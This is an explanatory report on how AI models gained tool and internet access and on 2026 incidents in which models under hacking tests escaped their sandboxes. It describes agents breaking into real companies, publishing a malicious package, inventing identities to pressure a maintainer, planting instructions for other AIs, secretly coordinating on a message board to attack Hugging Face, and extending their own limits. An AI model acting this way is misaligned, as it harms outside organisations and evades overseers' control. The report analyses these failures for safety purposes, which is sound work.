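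MCP spread very quickly. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported that by 9 December 2025 developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 97 million times a month, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the standard. Outsiders often built connectors before the AI companies did. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that someone had published an unofficial connector for Google Calendar by 5 December 2024, ten days after MCP came out. Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August.

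### Why one more connector can double the routes to harm

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent can read three things (emails, web pages and shared files) and act through two (email and the bank). A false invoice or hidden instruction in any of the sources could lead to a harmful action through either tool, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 routes from bad information to a bad action. If the bookkeeper then connects the supplier's ordering system, which the agent can both read and use to place orders, the number of routes doubles to 4 × 3 = 12. This is a rough count, since some routes are far more likely than others, but it shows why the risk can grow faster than the number of connectors.

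Different tools can also give an AI system access to the same data. Stein points out that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the password, or by running code with the right access keys. Someone who removes the dedicated tool may wrongly believe that ChatGPT can no longer reach the files.

A mistake also has wider effects when the tool can change things. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something. Measured by downloads, tools that act made up 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. Downloads don't show how often agents used each tool. Most of the tools that act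 are for medium-stakes work like editing files, but some can move money.

AI now also helps build the connectors. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein warns that AI may help make new tools faster than people can oversee them.

### Agents with the tools built in

By 2025, companies were selling agents that came with many of these tools. OpenAI's deep research agent could browse the web, read a user's files and run code. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a document describing the model's abilities, tests and risks, reports that the company carried out "rigorous safety testing" before launch. Two months later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could use tools while reasoning, including web browsing, file search, memory and automations (OpenAI, 2025).

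Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can take many steps after a single instruction, and browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet can book flights. Some of these agents have settings similar to Auto-GPT's continuous mode, such as Claude Code's "dangerously-skip-permissions".

Some agents now control physical equipment too. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes an agent for laboratory instruments with three modes. In "safe" mode it can only read, in "unsafe" mode a person must approve each change, and in "dangerous" mode the software approves everything. Users can at least tell from these names that they are giving up some protection. The designers intended the last mode for simulations and well-understood conditions, and a separate scanner checks the agent's code in every mode.

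| Date | Step | What a model could newly reach | What its makers published about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Search results and linked web pages | A discussion of live web access, with the risk judged "very low" |
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Other companies' services, and code in a sandbox | A summary of testers' findings and the safeguards added |
| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT | The web and stored files, in a loop | A warning about running it without approval |
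| 22 October 2024 | Computer use | Almost any program on a screen | A safety-level assessment and a warning about prompt injection |
| 25 November 2024 | MCP | Any service with a connector | Nothing in the announcement; consent rules in the specification |
| February–April 2025 | Deep research, o3 and o4-mini | Browsing, files and code within one task | System cards |

### What three research teams had assumed

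In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI and two universities built the AI Scientist, a system to do machine-learning research by itself. It generated ideas for experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, its code kept relaunching itself until someone stepped in. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

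The researchers had assumed that a two-hour limit would work even if the model didn't know about it. Chris Lu, a lead author, told The Stack that the model "wasn't aware of the constraints we set on it" and was only trying to fix problems it ran into. But Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software company Synopsys, said that letting an agent run its own code on what looked like production systems should "chill the blood" of security professionals.

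The team recommended that anyone else running the system strictly sandbox it and restrict its internet access. They also reported some unexpected benefits from the lack of guardrails, which may help explain why researchers put off adding them.

Later accounts of the sandbox are inconsistent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes the team as having run the code "within a controlled sandbox". But *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a newer paper on the same system, again describes minimal sandboxing and again recommends something stricter. If there was a sandbox, it can't have been very strong. Other researchers have been more careful. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), for instance, switches off network access by default before an experiment starts.

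In September 2024, OpenAI described a capture-the-flag exercise in which its o1 model was supposed to attack a practice system and retrieve hidden text. A bug had kept the system from starting, but a separate misconfiguration had given the model access to the testing machine's controls. The model used them to start a new copy of the system and retrieve the text.

The test as designed depended on the practice system working and the controls being out of reach, and neither was true. But the testers hadn't relied on the second condition for security. OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that the infrastructure "remained secure as it was designed to" despite the mistake. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but also saw elements of power seeking, since the model had responded to an impossible task by gaining more resources.

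OpenAI had rated o1's hacking risk as low, and the model solved none of the university-level challenges in the same set of tests. But it still found an opening its testers didn't know about. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model won't find a mistake in its own test environment. In 2026, similar mistakes left models under test connected to the public internet.

The researchers who trained ROME, an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, first learned of a problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. These included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. According to their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the researchers assumed it was an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured control on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

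But the violations kept coming back, with no clear pattern. When the team compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code. It had opened a connection from one server to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors for mining. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require either.

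The team had assumed that the sandbox would contain whatever the agent did, and at first they didn't suspect the agent. They note that the warning came from the firewall rather than the training measurements, and that without the firewall they might have taken much longer to notice. Afterwards they trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that they also tightened its restrictions.

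### Did evidence of safety come first?

Developers mostly gave models access to the internet and other software because it was useful, and the amount of safety evidence varied by developer. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed their own products before launching them, and some of the limits they chose were sensible. Auto-GPT came with a warning, the MCP announcement had no warning, and the AI Scientist's developers recommended a proper sandbox only after running the system without one.

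Even the better assessments relied heavily on the models being weak. That was reasonable for WebGPT in 2021 and for a model that scored 14.9% on computer tasks in 2024. But each new model makes evidence of weakness out of date, while the connectors stay in place. A calendar connector from 2024 can serve a model from 2026, and some 2026 models can break into companies. By the standard Nakano and colleagues proposed, developers would need to justify the same connection again, with stronger evidence, for every more capable model. OpenAI's system cards for deep research and o3 are a step in that direction, but they can't cover everything that outsiders have connected.

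None of this shows that the early decisions were wrong. A model that can only read web pages can't do much damage, and complete proof of safety would have taken a very long time.

### Learning by gradual exposure

Developers also argue that releasing a system carefully helps them gather evidence about it. OpenAI introduced plugins gradually to study their "real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". Real users upload strange files, visit badly designed websites and pursue goals that testers would not think of.

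Anthropic argued more specifically for releasing computer use early, while models were relatively harmless, so that developers could learn to deal with the problems before the stakes rose. It argued that future models might be dangerous enough to need much stronger safeguards, and that developers who waited until then to let models operate computers would first encounter the problems when mistakes were most serious.

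This is a good argument if developers can see what goes wrong, act on it and slow down when necessary. The record is mixed. OpenAI could limit the number of people using plugins, but nobody could do the same for Auto-GPT or for thousands of independently written connectors. The AI Scientist's developers identified the right lesson in 2024 and were still recommending it to others in 2026. The ROME team did change its training, but it learned about the problem by accident, so its experience is weak evidence for planned exposure. A long run of minor mistakes by weak models can also leave people too relaxed about stronger ones, as in Bostrom's story of the sandbox.

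The main reply to the argument is that access is hard to withdraw once people rely on it. By 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP downloads had passed 110 million a month, and both OpenAI's toolkit for building agents and the popular LangChain toolkit depended on the protocol. Removing it would break a lot of other people's software. Companies retire individual products, but AI systems tend to keep the access those products gave them. OpenAI now labels its plugins announcement "outdated", but web browsing and running code, the two plugins it hosted itself, became standard features of o3.

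A developer can also limit a connector without withdrawing it, by making it read-only by default or requiring approval for payments and deletions. These changes are easier to make before customers have built their work around wider access, so it would help to decide in advance which findings would trigger them. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to learn and improve in their announcements of plugins, computer use and MCP, but they didn't name any finding that would lead them to take access away.

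## How did safety tests end up attacking real companies?

In the first half of 2026, AI models broke into several real companies' computer systems while taking hacking tests. The security company Irregular had designed the tests for AI labs, which believed the tests had no internet connection. In July, models also acted against real people and organisations during a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models internet access.

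### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has found four incidents, spread over seven runs (a run is one attempt at an exercise). In each run, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. Anthropic dates one incident to January and the earliest of the others to April, and gives no separate dates for the rest. Three models were involved, of which the oldest was Claude Opus 4.7 and the newest was an internal research model.

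The January incident began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that another machine was already using. This cut the target off and made the exercise impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to stop seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for the flag, got into an outsider's machine, took control of it with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance.

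The incident with Opus 4.7 had the most serious effects of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, and a real company had almost the same name. In four runs, the model failed to find the flag in the practice system, came across the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a live database with several hundred rows. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, the model described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

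Claude Mythos 5 reached organisations it hadn't set out to attack. While trying to reach its flag, it published a harmful package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download most Python software. Preparing the package took more than a thousand actions, including a search for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

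The incident with the internal research model probably happened in June, judging by a date in the model's written reasoning. Its target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down in the middle of the exercise. The model searched for the missing machine, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic learned of all this by searching old transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. It began the search in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found three of the incidents.

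The review missed more transcripts from machines that turned out to have internet access, including those from the January incident. A mistake about which machines were online had made that incident possible, and a similar mistake helped to hide it. In response, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

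### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Three other labs had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had got online during an exercise that was meant to be isolated. The name of an invented target matched a real website's address, and a model broke into that website and also found and used credentials for it. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data.

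Meta followed a day later. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter about the incident. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and compared the incident to those at other companies, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). One person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). WUWM (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give further details.

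Google, the last of the four, confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly retrieved no information.

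The total number of organisations these models reached is unclear. Anthropic's incidents involved at least four, Google's three, and OpenAI's and Meta's one each. That adds up to at least nine, but some of these are probably the same company counted more than once. When Opus 4.7 got into the real company's system, it found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture-the-flag), and Anthropic suspects that other AI models had left them there. A business with no part in AI testing may have had several labs' models in its database without knowing it.

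### One fault or several?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular says every disclosure goes back to the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario. The labs' accounts don't entirely fit this explanation.

| Question | Irregular's account | The labs' accounts |
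|---|---|---|
| How many scenarios were involved? | One | Anthropic describes a different scenario for each incident |
| Which outsiders did the models reach? | Mainly one real domain, plus one site with a similar name | Google confirmed three companies; Anthropic reported at least four organisations |
| Why was the internet available? | Somebody made it available unintentionally | Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular; OpenAI and Meta blame a misconfiguration |
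| What did the models know about where to look? | The target's name and its addresses inside the practice network | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look |

The two accounts probably differ partly in emphasis. Irregular concentrates on the scenario with the matching name, which explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI incidents well. But in Anthropic's account, a matching name played no part in the harmful package, the machine that shut down after 24 hours or the abort command that failed. All the incidents involved an open connection. If "the same issue" means that connection, Irregular is right, but if it means the scenario, Anthropic's more detailed account contradicts it.

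A company can delete a single faulty scenario, but if the fault is in an environment that many scenarios use, each of them needs checking. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that by early August, Irregular was already calling the incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", which fits the evidence better than a single faulty scenario does.

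It is also unclear what kind of mistake left the connection open. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). That sounds as if somebody forgot a setting, but a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. In that case, a technician at Irregular could have set everything up as intended and still left open a connection that the lab thought was closed. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests something similar. A misunderstanding is harder to catch than a forgotten setting, which one careful person could notice, because the two organisations have to compare their assumptions to find it.

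Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents shared one cause, a badly configured test environment, they are about managing a supplier. They would be mostly about what AI can do if four labs had separately lost control of four models. This usefully corrects the impression that there were four independent break-outs. But the labs also contributed. Anthropic's prompts contained the false statement about the internet, and the abort command that failed was part of Anthropic's software.

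### What people got wrong

Irregular normally checks that a made-up company name doesn't belong to a real business. This time it missed a little-known domain, which it blamed on "human oversight". Even a perfect check can go out of date if somebody registers the name later. A matching name was harmless as long as the exercise was offline, so the name check was only a backup to keeping it offline.

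The labs told their models that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. The prompt didn't block that access or protect anyone, and it gave the models a reason to treat real websites as fakes. Realistic details are common in these exercises, and Anthropic points out that a convincing target doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. It thinks an accurate prompt might have led Claude to behave differently.

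That can't explain every case, though. Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was real, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic has since concluded that the reasoning of some of its models was biased towards continuing.

Irregular told the models where to find the target, but Anthropic's prompts never told them to stay there. At first, Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were off limits.

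Later experiments give this some support. Researchers took the Opus 4.7 transcript, restarted the model from various points and changed what it saw. Without changes, it acted against the real company in about 69% of the reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real, in the form of a registration record showing it was years old, barely changed the rate (67%). But a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a forceful note from the model's operator cut it to zero.

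The results for Mythos 5 are less encouraging. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. These runs lasted well over a thousand steps, so a rule in the opening prompt might have lost its effect long before it was needed. But the researchers added their reminders when the model was already close to doing harm, and a rule at the start might have kept it from getting that far.

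Neither company thoroughly tested, from inside the exercise environment, whether a model could get online. In the Opus 4.7 exercise, the environment had a direct internet connection, so loading a public web page from inside it would have revealed the connection.

The other exercises were harder to check. Opus 4.6 and the internal research model reached the internet through other machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during its task. A tester who tried only the first machine might have seen the page fail to load and wrongly concluded that the exercise was offline. A proper check has to cover everything the model might take over, which is hard to list in advance for a hacking test.

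At least two of the models got into trouble after their task became impossible and they had no working way to give up. Nobody had intended or planned for the tasks to become impossible. When Anthropic reran the internal research model with an approved way to give up, it abandoned the task every time within four steps of discovering that its target had gone. The January model had tried to use such an option, but it was broken. Failing to provide a working way to stop is perhaps the most avoidable of the mistakes, since it had nothing to do with how capable the models were or how they interpreted their surroundings.

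Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, though both companies could have done so. Irregular says this is difficult because a hacking test consists largely of suspicious behaviour, so ordinary security software raises the alarm constantly, and there is far too much data for people to read. It adds that the incidents usually came late, after hundreds of steps. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the practice system before it found the real company, but Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30.

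Irregular's explanation is less convincing for these exercises than for tests where a monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If a test is supposed to be offline, any traffic to the outside world indicates a fault, and a monitor can report it without determining its purpose.

### A rare event, many thousands of times

Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to test a model. In that time it runs at least thousands of simulations, typically varying the settings and including a second model for comparison. Attacks on outsiders occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

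Even a rate that low is unsafe when the number of runs is so large. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a lab that ordered 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one attack on an outsider. If four labs each ordered 5,000, the chance of at least one incident among them would be 86%.

The figure also measures how often a model attacked somebody outside, not how often the connection was open. Most models stayed inside the practice network even when they could have left it, so a tester could watch thousands of runs go as planned on a machine that was online the whole time. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is closed, much as good behaviour in Bostrom's sandbox was weak evidence that the AI was safe.

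The deadline probably made things worse, although Irregular doesn't say so. Two or three days for thousands of runs leaves little time to recheck every setting between batches. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that some security professionals have criticised the companies for not designing their sandboxes securely.

Irregular also defends internet access in principle, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. The lab may then release a dangerous model with safeguards that are too weak. This is a good reason to give models controlled access in some tests, but it doesn't excuse these incidents, because nobody had decided that the benefits of access were worth the risk. AISI did decide that for its own test, which also went wrong.

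### When the testers left the internet open

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared a new practice network with an existing one. Seven models attempted the networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers. Both choices were common practice.

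Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorised. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, the volunteers or staff who approve changes. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful, and tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might follow.

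Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none. These rates are much higher than Irregular's, but the two tests are not really comparable, because AISI gave its models internet access and some of them had faulty instructions.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how often this would happen again. A single agent took most of the actions during one long effort. The runs weren't independent either, because agents in separate sandboxes could still leave things for one another on the open internet. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's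 agent had left in public.

AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. It admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, because an alert person prevented it rather than a technical barrier. AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine, and contained it within about an hour.

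Faulty prompts contributed in some runs by making it look as if the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

Unlike Anthropic's prompts, the prompt named the practice networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. But it didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do with the internet. AISI wrote that it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. A person hired to test a company's security would probably understand that permission to download tools is not permission to deceive strangers, and AISI had in effect relied on the models to understand this too.

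### A decision made for weaker models

AISI had considered the risk of leaving internet access open and judged it acceptable for earlier generations of models. It now says, "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The original decision weighed the benefit of a more realistic test against the risk of an open internet connection. The benefit stayed much the same from one model to the next, but the risk depended on what a model could do online and how far it would go to finish its task. A model that gives up after a few failed commands can stay connected for days without bothering anyone, but the same connection is much more dangerous with a model that keeps going for days, invents people and writes to strangers.

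Nobody reconsidered the connection, perhaps because nothing about it had changed. Somebody would normally ask whether it was safe to open a closed network, but loading a new model into an existing test looks routine, even if the model is the biggest change to the test in a year. By the standard that Nakano and colleagues had proposed in 2021, somebody should have asked again whether the connection was safe each time a new model was loaded.

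AISI also set the loosest network limits on its most dangerous tests, the ones that told models to attack something. These tests had broad internet access because a realistic attack needs realistic tools. All of AISI's other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls.

It is harder to say when AISI should have changed its mind. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The disclosure was a clear warning about what models might do in a hacking test, but four days is not long for a public body to review its procedures. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July but didn't announce its findings until 30 July, so AISI probably couldn't have learned from them in time. The stronger criticism is that models had been improving for years, and AISI could have set a date or a capability level at which to review the decision.

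After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Comparing the two cases

The people running Irregular's exercises were wrong about the network connection, and a better check of it could have prevented those incidents. AISI's testers already knew what such a check would show, but they misjudged how the AI would behave.

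The cases also differ in how responsibility was divided. In Irregular's tests, a contractor controlled the machines and a lab wrote the prompt, so each could assume that the other had dealt with internet access. AISI controlled both the machines and the prompt, and could easily have settled the question itself.

Mythos 5 took part in both tests. In Irregular's, it was told in its prompt that it was offline, and it published harmful code on a public site. In AISI's, it had open internet access and tried to get harmful code into a public project, so the false prompt can't be the only reason for what it did. AISI isn't certain when its agents recognised that they were dealing with the real world, so the comparison doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew this in either test.

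In both cases, the testers had protected their own systems much better than anyone else's. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. AISI isolated its agents from the rest of its network, and none of them tried to break out. These barriers worked, but they did not protect other people's websites that were open to the internet.

How the outsiders fared depended a lot on their own defences. The company with the unlucky name lacked several common security measures, and Irregular says it was easy for most of the leading models to break into. A maintainer of the software project read the code and rejected it.

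## Why did the labs notice so late?

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They saw more in late June and early July. Each time, the people involved understood part of what was happening, and the agents either carried on or soon restarted. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

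This was an escape, because the agents got past real barriers, but ignorance also played a large part. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders of its incident response didn't know what some of their colleagues had already learned about the agents.

### Late May: odd behaviour in training

That spring, OpenAI was training several experimental models that it didn't plan to release. It had switched off internet access for many of the training tasks and intended the agents to work separately. But the agents all got software from the same internal service. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service turned into a message board.

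In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company responded poorly to early signs like these, but doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next.

The team may have taken the behaviour for a routine problem. Models in training often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI's technical report describes a constant effort to fight it. Some tasks are also impossible because of broken links or faulty settings, and models do strange things when they get stuck. A researcher who catches an agent cheating would normally repair the task and move on, leaving the security staff unaware that supposedly offline agents are online.

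Pausing the training would have delayed an experimental model and left expensive computers idle. It would also have kept the model from practising unapproved communication. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the attack.

### 27 June: an alert with an innocent explanation

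On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

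The responders noticed this alert, investigated it, and got the facts right. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which probably reassured them. But knowing that the scan came from a test doesn't establish whether the test was supposed to scan that network, or explain why agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were talking to each other.

Stopping would have delayed one set of test results. A simple calculation shows how little suspicion would have justified that. Let *c* be the cost of stopping, *L* the loss if the problem is real and the run continues, and *p* the chance that it is real. If stopping would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when:

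*p* > *c* / *L*

OpenAI's pause in early July lasted about two days. If a real incident would set research back by sixty days (an invented figure), then pausing makes sense whenever the chance of one is above 2/60, or about 3%. Sixty days is plausible, because after the break-in OpenAI paused an important part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August. Including Hugging Face's losses would lower the threshold further.

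The on-call staff couldn't have known how large the loss would be. If the worst outcome they imagined was a spoiled test result, letting the run finish would have seemed sensible.

### 5 July: repairing the wrong thing

By late on 4 July, the agents had used the software service so heavily that it stopped working. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had taken full control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within about six hours of opening the incident. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

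This would have been a good response to a human intruder, who loses access once the hole is closed, but OpenAI was about to restart the same models. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had made another. Some of them ran on the experimental model, which had been in training while the first board was in use, so erasing the messages didn't remove the habit of using one.

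According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on 5 July and did not understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI hasn't fully explained this gap and was still reviewing its procedures when it published its report.

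The tests were already off, so this was the least disruptive time to stop. Keeping them off for a few more days to find out what the agents had been writing to each other would only have delayed further results. But someone would have had to ask about the agents' behaviour, and the incident looked like a software problem.

### 8 to 21 July: two companies investigate one attack

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Outside investigators later found that roughly 1,200 of them had used the new message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July.

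The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Evidence of the attack's source was on OpenAI's own computers, where the agents had been posting Hugging Face's passwords and keys. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but it isn't clear whether this was before OpenAI got in touch.

On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving accounts on the software service. This time responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside website, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its systems, and the two companies realised they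 might be investigating the same attack.

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the 19 July alert, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also started attacking. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

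The earlier history emerged in stages. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI executives described months of cooperation between the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Axios concluded from it, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in a blog post published the same day.

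### Why the warnings didn't add up

OpenAI was running far more agents than people could watch. The outside investigators collected about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at one million tokens each, a transcript would take about 50 hours to read, and reading all of them would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The programmer Willison writes in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026) that with thousands of tasks running in parallel, he can see how a company might miss a few agents leaving each other notes. The number of agents explains why nobody was reading the transcripts, but not why the company noticed so late, because staff had found the message board by 27 June without reading them all.

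OpenAI also had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning and flagged suspicious behaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. Those evaluations also lacked the protections on OpenAI's released products, such as a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. As with other hacking tests, OpenAI had switched off its safeguards to measure everything its models could do. That is a reason to turn off filters that block a model's actions, but not to go without a monitor that only reports to staff, because the model can still show its full ability while being monitored.

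OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after the attack, when it had learned what behaviour to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had received a different alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

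The division of work therefore mattered at least as much as the missing monitors. Researchers were used to cheating models and security staff were used to intruders, but neither group was clearly responsible for a cheating model that behaved like an intruder. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, also points to gaps in both monitoring and governance. OpenAI now plans to define which teams must respond to such behaviour and who can stop a run.

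Before the attack, ExploitGym had already estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. When OpenAI checked its own results afterwards, it found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Somebody could have removed them or given the agents a way to report that they were stuck.

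Stopping a run was also hard. OpenAI is still building a system that lets responders quickly halt evaluations across the company. After the attack, it reported shutting down all work with the experimental model's family by 23 July, but then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. The company was giving the problem its full attention by then, so a single responder on a Saturday in June would probably have had even more trouble finding everything that was running.

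For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, but it might not have changed the result. The responders that day had a convincing explanation for the scan, which was that it was part of the hacking test. The new rule would have helped only if that explanation didn't count as showing that the alert was false.

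### How much the outside investigators could check

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI. The company invited three outsiders to investigate: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents and not the people responsible for them.

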